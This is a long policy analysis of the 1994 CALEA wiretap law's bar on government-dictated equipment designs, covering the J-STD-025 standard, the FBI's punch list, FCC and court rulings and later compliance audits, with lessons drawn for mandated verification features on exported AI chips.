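# CALEA's bar on government-dictated equipment designs, and whether it suits mandated AI chip features

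## What the provision says and why Congress wrote it

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) is a 1994 US law that requires telephone carriers to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. Carriers must make sure their equipment can do certain things for the police, but they choose how to build it. Section 103(b)(1), the design bar, gives law enforcement no authority under the Act to require a specific design.

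US lawmakers considering proposals to require location checks on exported AI chips must decide how much of the design to write into law. They could prescribe the mechanism, or they could state the required result and leave the engineering to the chipmaker, as Congress did with telephone carriers in 1994. Leaving the design to the chipmaker might produce features that work and that outsiders can check, or weak ones that nobody outside the company can assess.

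### What a wiretap needs from a telephone switch

Wiretapping the old telephone network was simple and cheap. Each telephone number had its own copper circuit, and an agent listened by connecting a device to it, according to *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The same circuit carried the signals for ringing and for lifting the receiver, so police equipment could on its own detect a call.

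Digital switching disrupted this in several ways. A digital line carries many conversations in one stream of bits, and software in the switch separates them. The same software can forward a subscriber's calls elsewhere, and those calls never reach the subscriber's own wire. Mobile phones have no wire and can pass from one carrier to another mid-call. Newer networks also moved the signalling onto a separate channel, away from the line the police were watching. Digital switches spread quickly, from nearly half of the major telephone companies' switches in 1989 to 80 percent by 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

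A wiretap on such a network depends on the switch, which has to find the target's traffic, copy it without copying anyone else's, collect the dialled numbers, and send everything to the police over a leased line without the target noticing. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning (1993), who supported the FBI's plans for a law, thought this was a modest request. She argued that a switch already has to isolate each bit stream to route it, so it could also send a duplicate to the police. Only the carrier could add that function, she wrote, because the government had no access to the switches. A wiretap law therefore had to apply to carriers, but her argument doesn't settle who should write the specification.

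The government also no longer had a single company to negotiate with. AT&T set the standards for the national network until the Bell System was broken up in 1984. After that, regional companies, mobile carriers and equipment makers each made their own technical decisions.

### Four capabilities and the design bar

In section 103(a), Congress required each carrier to ensure that its equipment, facilities and services can:

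1. isolate a subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, to the exclusion of anyone else's;
2. isolate call-identifying information (the origin, direction, destination or termination of a call) that is reasonably available to the carrier;
3. deliver both in a format that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises;
4. do all this unobtrusively, with a minimum of interference with service, while protecting both the secrecy of the tap and the privacy of communications that the police have no authority to intercept.

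Each of these is a capability requirement, a legal duty that specifies what equipment must be able to do. The duty does not cover information services such as email, and a carrier need not decrypt a message unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. In *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the House Judiciary Committee, which wrote the bill, read the duty narrowly. It described the four requirements as "both a floor and a ceiling" and added that a carrier need not make every component tappable, so long as the police can intercept each communication at some point in the network.

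The design bar, which follows directly, provides that CALEA "does not authorize any law enforcement agency or officer" either "to require any specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations" or "to prohibit the adoption of any equipment, facility, service, or feature". The FBI therefore cannot use CALEA to dictate how a manufacturer designs its switches, or to block a new calling feature because its agents cannot tap it.

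The clause is much narrower than a ban on government design. "This title" means Title I of the 1994 Act; the codified version, the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, uses "This subchapter". The clause limits what CALEA authorizes and doesn't take away any power that another statute grants. Congress can still pass a new law prescribing a design. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone carriers, is not a law enforcement agency, and elsewhere in the Act Congress expressly gave it power to write technical requirements. The police may also propose any design, provided the company can refuse it.

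The bar also covers more companies than the duty does. Only telecommunications carriers must provide the four capabilities, but the bar protects any provider of a wire or electronic communication service, along with equipment manufacturers and support companies. It protects an email provider, for example, even though the provider has no duty under section 103(a). The House committee's version of the bar covered the design of "features or system configurations", and Congress added equipment, facilities and services in the text it enacted on October 25, 1994.

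### Who supplies the technical detail

The four required capabilities are too general to build a switch from. Section 107(a) requires the Attorney General to consult industry associations, standard-setting bodies, telephone users and state utility commissions. Under its safe harbor, a carrier complies with the law if it follows a publicly available standard adopted by an industry association or standard-setting organization. Carriers may instead meet the four requirements some other way. If no standard exists, they may launch new services anyway, but they must still meet the requirements. Manufacturers must supply the features carriers need at a reasonable charge.

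Under section 107(b), if industry issues no standard, or if a government agency "or any other person" thinks the standard is deficient, the agency or person may petition the FCC to set technical requirements by rule. The FCC's requirements must meet the four capabilities by cost-effective methods, protect the privacy of calls the government isn't authorized to intercept, hold down the cost to residential customers, encourage new technology and allow reasonable time for the change. A privacy group has the same right to petition as the FBI, and both sides later used it in the dispute over J-STD-025, the industry's first wiretap standard.

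The design bar therefore mainly changes who decides on technical requirements. The FBI cannot impose a particular requirement on its own authority, but it can argue for one before the FCC, and carriers must comply if it wins. The House committee wanted that proceeding to be open to public scrutiny and judicial review.

Section 108 limits the courts as well. A judge may order a carrier to comply only after finding that the police have no reasonable alternative, such as another technology or another carrier's facilities, and that compliance is "reasonably achievable" with available technology, or would have been if the carrier had acted in time. The House Judiciary Committee explained that a carrier may therefore sell a service that it cannot reasonably make tappable. A court can keep a product off the market only if both conditions are met.

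The safe harbor's wording was a problem from the start. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that it was unclear what "adopted by an industry association" meant. Accredited standards bodies have formal approval steps, while a trade association may work by loose consensus. The Electronic Communications Service Provider Committee, the main forum where carriers and police were then working out solutions, was not accredited, and its industry members had asked about the official status of their work without getting a definite answer. The Office suggested that the government certify the industry's technical requirements or refer them to the FCC for adoption. Either step would have approved the requirements without examining the switches built to meet them.

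### From the FBI's bill to the compromise

The FBI's first proposals were very different from the law Congress passed. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, an early 1992 version would have had the FCC write the rules with the Attorney General, who could close the proceedings to the public. The Christian Science Monitor, in *New Phones Stymie FBI Wiretaps*, reported that the proposal covered email, fax machines, networked computers and virtually every office telephone system in the country. Within the government, the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for federal agencies, objected that the FCC or another agency would have to approve or reject new telephone equipment mainly on whether the FBI could tap it.

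In May 1992 the FBI (1992) proposed a bill that put the duty in the statute itself. Providers would have to deliver intercepted calls to a remote government facility in real time, separated from other people's traffic, whatever calling features the target used, without detection and without degrading service. On paper, the FBI was already asking for capabilities and prescribed no design. But the Attorney General's role alarmed the industry. He alone could enforce the duty, and he could waive it for any company that asked, with no stated criteria. A company unsure whether its product complied would have had good reason to build whatever the Justice Department preferred.

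A coalition of computer companies, telephone companies and civil liberties groups emphasized this in a report that Senator Patrick Leahy (1992) placed in the Congressional Record under *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*. The coalition argued that existing wiretap law applied to communications networks as they were and gave the government no right to redesign them. It called the exemption power "vague and standardless". It also compared the 856 wiretaps that courts authorized in 1991 with some 138 million telephone lines, and warned that criminals might find and exploit mandatory back doors. Denning replied that good security could contain that risk. She also reported that the FBI had sought voluntary cooperation for more than two years before concluding that industry would not commit without a mandate.

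By March 1994, the FBI's informal survey of police agencies had found 91 cases of technical trouble with wiretaps. Because some people still doubted the problem, the FBI followed up and raised the count to 183. The largest group, 54 cases, involved mobile systems with too few ports for the number of taps, which is more a capacity shortage than a design fault. Another 33 involved dialled digits that agents could not capture while they listened to the call, and 30 involved features such as speed dialling and call forwarding. Outsiders could not examine the cases because the FBI gave Congress the details in confidence. *Electronic Surveillance* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, found that the problem was real but limited, since agencies could still carry out most court-approved wiretaps. It also found that the police had reasonably defined the capabilities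 they needed but had not yet defined precisely how much capacity, and that nobody could estimate the total cost.

The industry's change of mind probably mattered more. Roy Neel, who spoke for the local telephone companies, conceded at a hearing in August 1994 that police would soon lose much of their ability to wiretap "in a number of cases with new enhanced services". Two days earlier, Representatives Don Edwards and Henry Hyde had introduced H.R. 4922, the bill that became CALEA.

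The House Judiciary Committee said the bill had three aims: to preserve a narrow wiretap capability, to protect privacy, and to avoid holding back new services. The design bar most directly served the third. Under the bill, the committee wrote, "the telecommunications industry itself shall decide how to implement law enforcement's requirements", so that companies whose future depended on innovation would have a key role in interpreting those requirements. It called the result the exact opposite of the original versions, which would have kept untappable services off the market. A funding deal settled much of the remaining disagreement. As Edwards and Representative Rick Boucher described it, the government would pay to retrofit existing switches and the FCC would decide who paid for new ones. The FBI, the telephone companies' association and the EFF had all accepted the deal in principle.

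| | FBI bill, May 1992 | CALEA, October 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All electronic communication providers and operators of private office exchanges | Telecommunications carriers |
| Time allowed | 18 months on the public network, 3 years elsewhere | 4 years, with extensions possible |
| Who can exempt a class of companies | Attorney General | FCC, after consulting the Attorney General |
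| Cost of changing existing equipment | No provision | $500 million authorized; a carrier whose request for payment fails counts as compliant until a major upgrade |
| Conditions on a court order | None stated | No reasonable alternative for police, and compliance reasonably achievable |
| Limit on police power over design | None | Section 103(b)(1) |

The committee expected published standards and open FCC proceedings to make the process accountable. It supported industry control for the sake of innovation, and did not argue that intercept functions would work better if manufacturers designed them. Neither its bill nor the final Act provided for anyone outside the industry to test the finished equipment before it went into service.

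### Performance standards and the need to measure

Regulators call a rule a performance standard if it sets a result and leaves the method to the company, as when a factory must keep its emissions below a limit. They call it a design standard if it prescribes the method, component or configuration, as when the factory must install a particular filter. Section 103(a) is a performance standard, and the design bar keeps the police from turning it into a design standard.

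Whichever kind of rule a legislature picks, someone has to decide whether a product meets it. Under self-certification, the maker declares that it does, with no outside test before sale. Under third-party certification, an independent body tests and approves the product before sale. Either method can be used with either kind of rule, so a law can leave the design entirely to the maker and still require an outside laboratory to test the finished product.

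Scholars of performance standards have mainly found that they work when the result can be measured and someone measures it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead, sets out the conditions, and Coglianese's *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) revisits them more sceptically. Measuring the wrong thing can be as bad as not measuring. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years while polluting far more on the road, because the company had programmed them to recognize the test.

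CALEA does only moderately well on this criterion. Some of its results are easy to observe, since police learn the first time they use a tap whether it delivers the target's calls. But Congress attached no numbers to words like "expeditiously" and "unobtrusively". The FBI supplied some in its own requirements document, such as a 24-hour limit for carriers to switch on a tap after a lawful request. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that some carriers disputed the FBI's reading of the Act.

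The privacy half of the fourth capability is even harder to measure. Denning accepted that an intruder who broke into a switch might use its intercept function to eavesdrop. The police would have no reason to notice, because their own taps would still work normally. A carrier can therefore satisfy the police and still have dangerous equipment, and the Act doesn't make anyone outside the company responsible for checking.

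The same difficulty arises with chip governance features, which are functions in or around an AI chip that let someone verify or limit where or how the chip is used. One example is location verification, which checks that a chip is where its export licence requires it to be. Another is remote attestation, in which a device sends a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. Police can usually tell when a wiretap has failed because they hear nothing, but a chip that reports a false location may look exactly like one that reports its true location. A performance standard for chips would therefore depend more heavily on outside testing than CALEA does. The bar would also need careful wording, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, both writes rules and employs enforcement agents.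 If the bar restrained only "law enforcement", it would be open to dispute whether it covered BIS.

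## The wiretap standard for telephone switches, 1995 to 2002

According to the FBI's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA)*, the Attorney General delegated the running of CALEA to the FBI in February 1995, and the bureau set up a CALEA Implementation Section to deal with the industry. The FBI had to help carriers meet a duty that was too general to build equipment from, but under the design bar it had no authority to fill in the details.

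### From the FBI's interface document to J-STD-025

Subcommittee TR45.2 of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an accredited standards body, was responsible for drafting the standard. In 1996, without waiting for the subcommittee's draft, the FBI gave the industry its own Electronic Surveillance Interface document, which specified the messages a switch should send to the police and their format. The document was formally only a proposal, but companies objected that it amounted to a design. A specification that detailed determines much of the software behind it, and carriers had reason to take the FBI's preferences seriously because they could be fined up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply with CALEA.

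The argument over delivery interfaces, the protocols that carriers use to send intercepted calls to the police, was typical. The FBI wanted the standard to allow only a few. It argued that otherwise each carrier could pick its own, and police agencies would have to equip themselves for scores of them. PrimeCo, a mobile carrier, replied that a limit would discourage new services. The Justice Department conceded in February 1998 that CALEA did not mandate a single interface. The FCC rejected the FBI's demand in its *Third Report and Order* (1999) because it saw nothing in the Act that limited the number of interfaces.

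In the spring of 1997, TIA put a draft standard to a ballot open to all interested participants. Police agencies had votes in the subcommittee, as did carriers and manufacturers, and they opposed the draft, which left out capabilities the FBI considered essential. In July the mobile carriers' trade association, CTIA, asked the FCC to write the standard because industry and police had reached an impasse, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). TIA and a second standards group, Committee T1, nevertheless published J-STD-025 as an interim standard that December.

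Once J-STD-025 was published, the safe harbor covered any carrier that followed it, so the FBI gained nothing more by voting no. The bureau then had to persuade the FCC that the standard was deficient.

### What the standard specified

J-STD-025 divides a wiretap into three stages. The carrier picks up the target's calls at an intercept access point, such as a switch. A delivery function then sends them out of the carrier's network to a collection function, where the police receive them on equipment they buy themselves.

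The calls travel over call content channels, which carry the conversation, and call data channels, which carry messages about the call. The police need a different court order for each. To listen, they need a wiretap warrant under Title III of a 1968 crime statute, and a judge must find probable cause and conclude that ordinary investigation has failed or would fail. To collect numbers, they need only a pen register order (for outgoing calls) or a trap and trace order (for incoming ones), which a court issues once an officer certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation. An agency with just a pen register order should therefore receive only the data channel.

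On the data channel, the switch sends the police a message at each stage of a call. An origination message means the target has placed a call, and includes the number dialed. A termination attempt message means a call is coming in. An answer message gives the number where someone picked up, if it differs from the number dialed. A change message means the call's identity has changed, for example because two calls merged, and a release message means the call has ended. For mobile phones, the standard added the location of the antenna tower at the start and end of a call, if the police had authority to receive it. For packet data, where a network breaks a communication into separately addressed pieces, carriers would deliver the whole packet, including both the address and the contents.

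The engineers also left timing open, requiring "expeditious access" to call data without giving a number of seconds, and the FBI complained that carriers could put the intercept access point wherever they liked. J-STD-025 was in effect a design standard for the messages the switch sent out, but it let the manufacturer decide how the switch worked internally. It differed from the FBI's interface document mainly in who had written it and what it left out.

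### The punch list

Within four months, a privacy group and law enforcement had both challenged the standard. On March 26, 1998, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) petitioned the FCC to remove the location and packet provisions. The Justice Department and the FBI petitioned the next day to add nine capabilities, which became known as the punch list. TIA then asked the FCC to decide whether its own standard required too much or too little.

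The FCC settled these petitions in August 1999. It kept everything in J-STD-025, including both provisions CDT had challenged. It also required six of the nine punch-list items and rejected the other three. The figures below show the revenue five manufacturers expected from carriers for each item, on top of $916 million for the core standard.

| Punch-list item | What the police would receive | Price | FCC, 1999 | Court, 2000 | FCC, 2002 |
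|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference call content | Talk on a conference call the target set up, including among people on hold | $37m | Required in part | Not challenged | Required |
| Party hold, join, drop | A message whenever someone joins, leaves or goes on hold | $64m | Required | Struck down | Required |
| Subject-initiated signaling | A message when the target uses features such as call forwarding or call waiting | $35m | Required | Struck down | Required |
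| In-band and out-of-band signaling | Notice of ringing, busy tones and message lights sent to the target | $57m | Required | Struck down | Required |
| Timing information | A time stamp on each message, and a delivery deadline | $20m | Required in part | Not challenged | Required |
| Dialed digit extraction | Digits the target presses after a call connects | $121m | Required | Struck down | Required, with an off switch |
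| Surveillance status | Confirmation that the tap is on the right line and working | $37m | Refused | Not challenged | Not required |
| Continuity check tone | A tone showing that the link to the police is live | $3m | Refused | Not challenged | Not required |
| Feature status | Notice when the target adds or drops calling features | $40m | Refused | Not challenged | Not required |

The FBI wanted each message to arrive within three seconds 99 percent of the time, with a time stamp accurate to 100 milliseconds. It called this "a performance standard, not a design standard" because carriers could meet the figures however they liked. TIA proposed eight seconds, 95 percent of the time, and 200 milliseconds, and it wanted to measure the delay from a later point, when the delivery function detected the message. The FCC found the FBI's figures overly stringent and possibly too costly, given how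 differently carriers had built their networks. It adopted TIA's figures but measured the delay from the FBI's starting point, when the information reaches the intercept access point. The FBI was right that it had proposed a performance standard, but a strict enough performance standard can still rule out some designs.

The FCC required carriers to let police hear a conference call only until the target hung up. While the target had the others on hold, the switch kept the target's circuit to the conference, so police could still hear the rest of the conversation. After the target disconnected, the conversation no longer ran to or from the target's service, so the carrier did not have to supply it.

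The three items the FCC refused would all have helped the police check their taps. Under section 103, a carrier "shall ensure" that its equipment is capable of interception, and the FBI argued that a carrier that took no steps to monitor a tap was not "ensuring" anything. The FCC said that "ensurance" was not itself a capability, and read the section to mean that the equipment must have the capability but the carrier need not continually prove or verify it. It expected carriers and police to work together to keep taps running, and noted that carriers could supply the three features voluntarily or for payment.

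Cost cannot explain this, at least for the continuity tone, which was the cheapest item on the list at $3 million. Silence on a tapped line can mean that the target is not calling anyone or that the link has failed, and the tone would have let the police tell which. TIA had a more substantial objection to status messages, which would have required a mobile carrier to confirm electronically that every relevant switch was correctly configured. But the FCC's reasoning applied equally to both features, whatever their cost. The FCC accepted that a law could require a capability without giving the user a right to a built-in means of checking it.

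### What counts as call-identifying information

Most of the remaining dispute concerned CALEA's definition of call-identifying information, which covers dialing or signaling data that identify a communication's "origin, direction, destination, or termination". J-STD-025 interpreted all four nouns as telephone numbers. For example, the origin was the caller's number and the destination was the number called.

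The FCC had read the words much more broadly in 1999. Under its reading, joining a conference call identified an origin, dropping off was a termination, and a party on hold was a "temporary origin" or a "temporary termination". Two industry associations and CDT challenged the order together, and three other civil liberties groups brought their own petition.

Judge Tatel (2000), writing for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court in Washington in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, found the definition of call-identifying information ambiguous. To argue that it covered only numbers, the challengers could cite the House committee's report, which described the information mostly in terms of numbers, and the pen register statute, which covered only numbers. But Congress had used "telephone number" elsewhere in the Act and not in this definition, and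 had added "signaling" to "dialing". It had also barred the police from getting a subscriber's location with a pen register order alone, an exception that would have been pointless if call-identifying information included only numbers.

Courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the agency had to explain its reading, and the FCC had not. Tatel pointed out that the FCC had used "origin" for a caller's number, for the tone announcing a waiting call and for the act of adding that call to a conversation, without explaining why the word covered all three. He considered the omission especially serious because Congress had given industry "the first crack at developing standards". The FCC could change J-STD-025 only after finding it deficient, and it had identified nothing wrong with the standard's definitions.

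The court also rejected the FCC's cost reasoning. To meet CALEA's cost conditions, the FCC had compared each item's price with that of the core standard and concluded that the price was "not so exorbitant" as to require exclusion. Together the nine items added more than 45 percent to the core cost. When the FCC's lawyer was asked at the hearing whether 90 percent would have been too much, he answered, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

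The court struck down four of the punch-list items and sent them back to the FCC. Nobody had challenged the other two of the six items that the FCC counted as adopted, which Tatel counted as adopted only in part. The court upheld both provisions that CDT had attacked, on antenna location and packet data. The FCC had explained that an antenna's location was the mobile equivalent of what a fixed telephone number already revealed, and it had refused a New York police request for more precise tracking by triangulation. It had also asked TIA to study how to separate packet addresses from contents. Tatel added that the FCC had been wrong to suggest that the standard might entitle police to contents without the proper warrant.

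### The FCC's second attempt

The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002), adopted that April, reinstated all four items and supplied the missing reasons. According to the order, J-STD-025 had confused origins and terminations with the information that identifies them. An origin is the party or place that starts a call, and a telephone number is only one way to identify it. A termination is the party or place at the end of a communication path.

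The main example of a gap in the industry's definition came from the standard's own diagrams. One showed that when the target talks to A while B waits on hold, B's path ends inside the telephone switch. That end point is not a party to the call and has no telephone number, so the industry's definition did not cover it. The FCC did not think anyone could turn the FBI's proposed definitions into actual network capabilities, so it rejected them and adapted the industry's. Under the new definition, putting B on hold creates a new termination, which the carrier must report.

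The FCC gave the industry's expertise less weight on the legal question. Several carriers urged it to defer to the engineers who had written J-STD-025. The FCC replied that Congress had given it the job of resolving these disputes, and that it could not do so by accepting one side's answer.

The FCC calculated that, at worst, carriers would pass on the full price of the four items, and each mobile subscriber would pay about $1.45 once and each household with a fixed line about $1.20. It expected the real figures to be much lower because the FBI was by then paying for software under agreements with five manufacturers. The software covered the core standard and all six items, and the FBI told the FCC that the agreements covered about 90 percent of the switches in use. Carriers had to provide all six items by June 30, 2002.

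### Digits dialed after the call connects

Dialed digit extraction was the most expensive item and the hardest to classify. A target who wants to hide a call, or just use a calling card, might first dial a toll-free number to reach a long-distance company. The local carrier's switch decodes the tones, routes the call and connects it. Engineers call this point cut-through, and the switch then releases its tone decoder for other calls. The target next dials the ten-digit number of the person he wants to reach. The local carrier transmits these digits as sound, just as it transmits speech.

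Investigators want those ten digits because without them the call data show only a call to a long-distance company. But the target may instead have called a bank and entered an account number or PIN, or called a pharmacy and entered a prescription number. These entries use the same tones as phone numbers, and in 2002 the FCC found no technology that could separate the two.

Carriers argued that anything after cut-through was content. Verizon accepted that a number dialed through a calling card service was call-identifying, but only for the long-distance company that used it to route the call. The FBI replied that this would lead to absurd results. A local carrier uses only the area code to route an ordinary long-distance call, so by that reasoning it could withhold the other seven digits. The FCC agreed that the definition applies to the communication, regardless of how a particular carrier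 uses the digits.

That left the question of how the police should get them, and the parties proposed three alternatives to extraction by the carrier:

- The police could get a wiretap warrant and take the digits from the content channel. In 1999 the FCC objected that this would impose a much higher standard of proof for information that it thought a pen register order covered.
- They could serve a pen register order on the long-distance company. A caller might pass through several companies in turn, however, and the police would learn the name of each only from the one before.
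- They could take the content channel under a pen register order and decode the tones on their own equipment. The FBI put the cost to the police at up to $20 million a year, and the carrier would be sending them the entire conversation.

The 1999 order therefore required the carrier to extract all the digits and send them over the data channel. AirTouch, a mobile carrier, cited a vendor's estimate of about $1,000 per extraction. At that price, a switch able to run 200 taps at once would need roughly $200,000 of equipment, about as much as the software for the entire punch list. The FCC admitted it was concerned that police could collect bank account numbers with only a pen register order, but it imposed the requirement anyway.

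The court criticized this part of the order most sharply. CALEA obliged the FCC to protect communications that the police have no authority to intercept, but the FCC had rejected the more private alternatives largely because they would burden the police. Tatel observed that any privacy protection burdens the police to some extent. The FCC's lawyer said that the agency had addressed privacy "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying", but Tatel held that neither could substitute for reasoned decision making.

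In 2002 the FCC required carriers to be able to extract dialed digits, but left courts to decide whether a pen register order is enough to obtain them. A carrier that doubts that the order is enough may decline to supply the digits, and the police must then convince a judge. To decline, the carrier needs to be able to turn extraction off without disabling everything else in the same software, so the FCC's rule requires dialed digit extraction to come "with a toggle feature that can activate/deactivate this capability".

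The toggle is a sensible response to the legal uncertainty, but it is technically crude because it delivers either every digit or none. A judge could not use it to give police the telephone numbers while withholding the PINs. The FCC's finding on cost-effectiveness is also weaker than it first appears. The FCC said it could not compare costs because no alternative existed, but it had just ruled out the three above on other grounds.

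The FBI argued throughout that digit extraction was "merely a capability" and so did not conflict with the design bar. That argument is partly defensible, since manufacturers could choose how to build the extractor. But the final rule specified the information to be delivered, the channel for delivering it and the off switch. The design bar had only kept the FBI from deciding those details alone.

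### Public argument and lost time

Supporters of CALEA's arrangement can point to what the FBI failed to get once it had to argue its case in public. The FCC refused three items, declined to limit the number of delivery interfaces, ended interception of conference calls when the target hangs up, and relaxed the timing requirements. The court then made the FCC take privacy and cost seriously, after which the FCC required the toggle. An FBI specification with the force of law would have faced less of this scrutiny.

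It is harder to credit all this to the design bar. The FCC based its refusals on the wording of the four required capabilities, and the court relied on the cost and privacy conditions in section 107(b). The bar contributed by sending the FBI to a forum where those provisions applied. There is even less evidence that the bar protected innovation. TIA warned that a premature rule for packet data could force companies to redesign or abandon some technologies, and the FCC held off writing one, but this is better evidence of the FCC's caution than of any service being saved.

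The process was also less open than the House committee had hoped. The manufacturers gave the FCC their cost estimates in confidence, and outsiders saw only the totals. Three civil liberties groups complained that the FCC reviewed only the disputed parts of J-STD-025, which left most of an industry-written standard without public scrutiny. The FBI could also get around the dispute by paying manufacturers, because the design bar stops the police from requiring a feature but not from buying it. CTIA warned that the bureau's agreements with manufacturers might lead carriers to install all the punch-list features before anyone had decided whether they were lawful. By 2002 the five manufacturers had put all six items into a single software upgrade, and the FCC cited this as a reason that requiring the disputed four might add little to carriers' costs.

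The dates strongly support the complaint about delay. Congress had given carriers until October 25, 1998. The FCC moved the deadline for the core standard to June 30, 2000. It moved the deadline for the punch list to September 2001 and then, after the court's decision, to June 2002, 44 months after the original date. Some carriers got even more time. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists about 1,000 carriers with provisional extensions in November 2000, and some extensions for the punch list ran until June 2004. In March 1998, AT&T Wireless and the manufacturers Lucent and Ericsson had told the FCC that they were reluctant to build because any change to an unstable standard might force them to redo expensive work.

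The slower forum explains only part of the delay. The FCC granted the first extension because compliant equipment did not exist, and it kept the June 2000 deadline for the core standard, which accounted for more than two-thirds of the manufacturers' estimated revenue, while the argument over the rest continued. Section 104 of CALEA also allows a rough comparison, because it let the Attorney General decide how many simultaneous taps carriers must be able to handle, and the design bar did not apply to that decision. The FBI published a first notice of those numbers in October 1995, a second in January 1997 and the final one in March 1998, three months after the industry had published J-STD-025.

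## Intercept equipment in service: who tested it and what failed

By June 2002 the telephone industry had a settled wiretap standard, and most carriers could get compliant software at the FBI's expense. Whether the software worked and was safe to have inside a switch then depended on how each carrier installed and maintained it. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from government auditors, officials who wanted a tougher law, and a few academic researchers.

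### Counting switches without inspecting them

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General audited the program in 2006, when the FBI had spent about $450 million. Roughly $400 million of that paid for licences for intercept software from manufacturers such as Nortel, Lucent and Motorola. The rest bought an add-on that let police receive a tap over an ordinary telephone line. Carriers got the software free, but they still had to activate it, work out procedures and sometimes add hardware. The auditors had the FBI's estimate of how many switches were ready and asked eight carriers for their own figures.

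| Switches | Ready, by the FBI's national estimate | Ready, by the eight carriers' own count |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-line | 10 to 20 percent | 2,909 of 5,420 (54 percent), including every switch installed since 1995 |
| Mobile, installed before 1995 | About 50 percent | None in use |
| Mobile, installed since 1995 | About 90 percent | 872 of 872 |

The FBI did not base its estimate on a direct count. It had offered to support carriers that asked the FCC for more time if they gave it their schedules for activating each switch. About 1,400 carriers asked for an extension in 2000 and only about 400 in 2004, so the FBI concluded that the other 1,000 had finished the work. It also treated as compliant the 15 to 20 percent of fixed-line switches for which no carrier had sought an extension. Either assumption would have led the FBI to count a carrier that had ignored the law as compliant. The auditors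 pointed out that the 400 carriers were not necessarily among the original 1,400, and that even the FCC had no complete list of carriers.

The carriers' own figures were also hard to check. One company did not know how many of its 270 switches dated from before 1995. CALEA required carriers to comply but not to show that they had. FCC officials told the auditors that some carriers reported that they had never received a wiretap request, and the officials could not tell whether those carriers were ready for one or were taking the risk that none would arrive.

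*Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, had already recommended that the FBI collect data on which switches complied. The FBI replied that carriers had no obligation to supply it. In March 2004, a month before the audit, the Justice Department had asked the FCC for rules that would let the commission demand the information. The FCC had not ruled by November 2005, and the FBI mailed a voluntary survey instead.

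### Who tested the software

The FBI's agreements with manufacturers required the software they covered to pass an FBI inspection before release. They also included a little over $500,000 for carriers to help with testing, about 0.1% of the money spent on licences. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General described this as a condition of particular contracts, not a comprehensive testing program.

After that, the industry did its own testing. Large carriers such as Verizon had staff who tested new software on their networks. Smaller carriers pooled their testing and often used an outside firm, Telcordia, while cable companies shared a laboratory, CableLabs. Carriers told the auditors that manufacturers had supplied flawed intercept software, which the carriers then had to fix at significant expense. Some wanted the government to provide a facility where manufacturers would test software before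 releasing it, because only the government had enough power to hold manufacturers to the requirements. The design bar protects these carriers, and they evidently did not think government tests would take away their freedom to choose a design.

An FBI official said the flaws arose partly because CALEA standards are deliberately broad and programmers sometimes guess wrongly what they mean. The official added that every combination of carrier and manufacturer needs its own version of the software.

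The FBI thought it was the best judge of whether a tap met police needs, but it objected that testing every manufacturer's software in every carrier's network would be an enormous burden and that CALEA provided no money for it. Title III, the wiretap statute, was also an obstacle. A carrier may intercept calls on its own network in the course of providing service, but the statute has no exemption that lets police take part in tests on subscribers' real communications. The auditors recommended that the FBI find out whether it could lawfully and practically sponsor testing. By the time of a later audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the fund that had paid for the software was empty.

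Even when intercept equipment had been tested, a carrier could reject the results. SBC, a large regional telephone company, told the FCC that it could not deploy Siemens's intercept software by the June 2002 deadline. It expected the FBI to reply that the software had worked in tests with a small rural carrier. SBC argued that its own network was vastly different, and that CALEA prohibited the FBI or any other agency from dictating its network architecture. This stretched the design bar too far, since the FBI was disputing an excuse for delay, not ordering SBC to adopt an architecture. SBC's objection to the evidence was stronger, because a test on one small network proves little about a large one. But SBC also said it needed more time because "significant issues remain untested", and under CALEA nobody else had a duty to test them.

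### What police found when they used it

Where carriers had activated the software, police mostly liked it. A New York official told the auditors that his agency could now start a tap on a mobile phone within a day. Before, officers and carrier staff had to be at the switch, and intercepted data could take weeks to arrive. The new software let a carrier's staff set up any tap in the network from one central location.

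The FBI gave the auditors 57 case examples from around the country, including 27 successful intercepts and 23 failures. Sixteen of the failures involved push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service that some carriers had launched without any intercept function. Three involved internet telephony, two involved prepaid cards or phones, and two involved missing audio. The FBI chose these cases, and the auditors doubted how much they proved. Still, the cases suggest that intercepts usually failed because nobody had built an intercept function for the service, and seldom because an existing one had broken.

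Police who spoke directly to the auditors said that carriers upgraded their switches in the middle of the night and cut off taps without telling anyone, and that some technicians did not know how to activate the intercept function on a switch that had it. They also said that carriers' support staff saw the intercepted data hours after the police did, so they could not help during a problem. One carrier replied that it traced about half of the complaints to police who lacked the expertise to run their own collection equipment. The continuity tone and status message that the FCC had refused to require in 1999 might have settled some of these disputes.

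The FCC's refusal to limit delivery interfaces also raised costs for police, as the FBI had warned. By 2006 carriers were using four kinds of connection, and police needed different equipment to receive them. Two fixed-line carriers in California told a local agency that they complied with CALEA but would deliver taps only over a dedicated high-capacity line to each switch. The agency's area had about 225 of their switches, and installing the lines would have cost it about $292,500. The agency kept using traditional wiretaps, which lacked the features the FBI had spent years arguing for. Carriers also charged about $2,200 for each new tap, compared with $250 for a traditional one. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that a carrier's compliance is useless to an agency that can't afford to receive the carrier's data.

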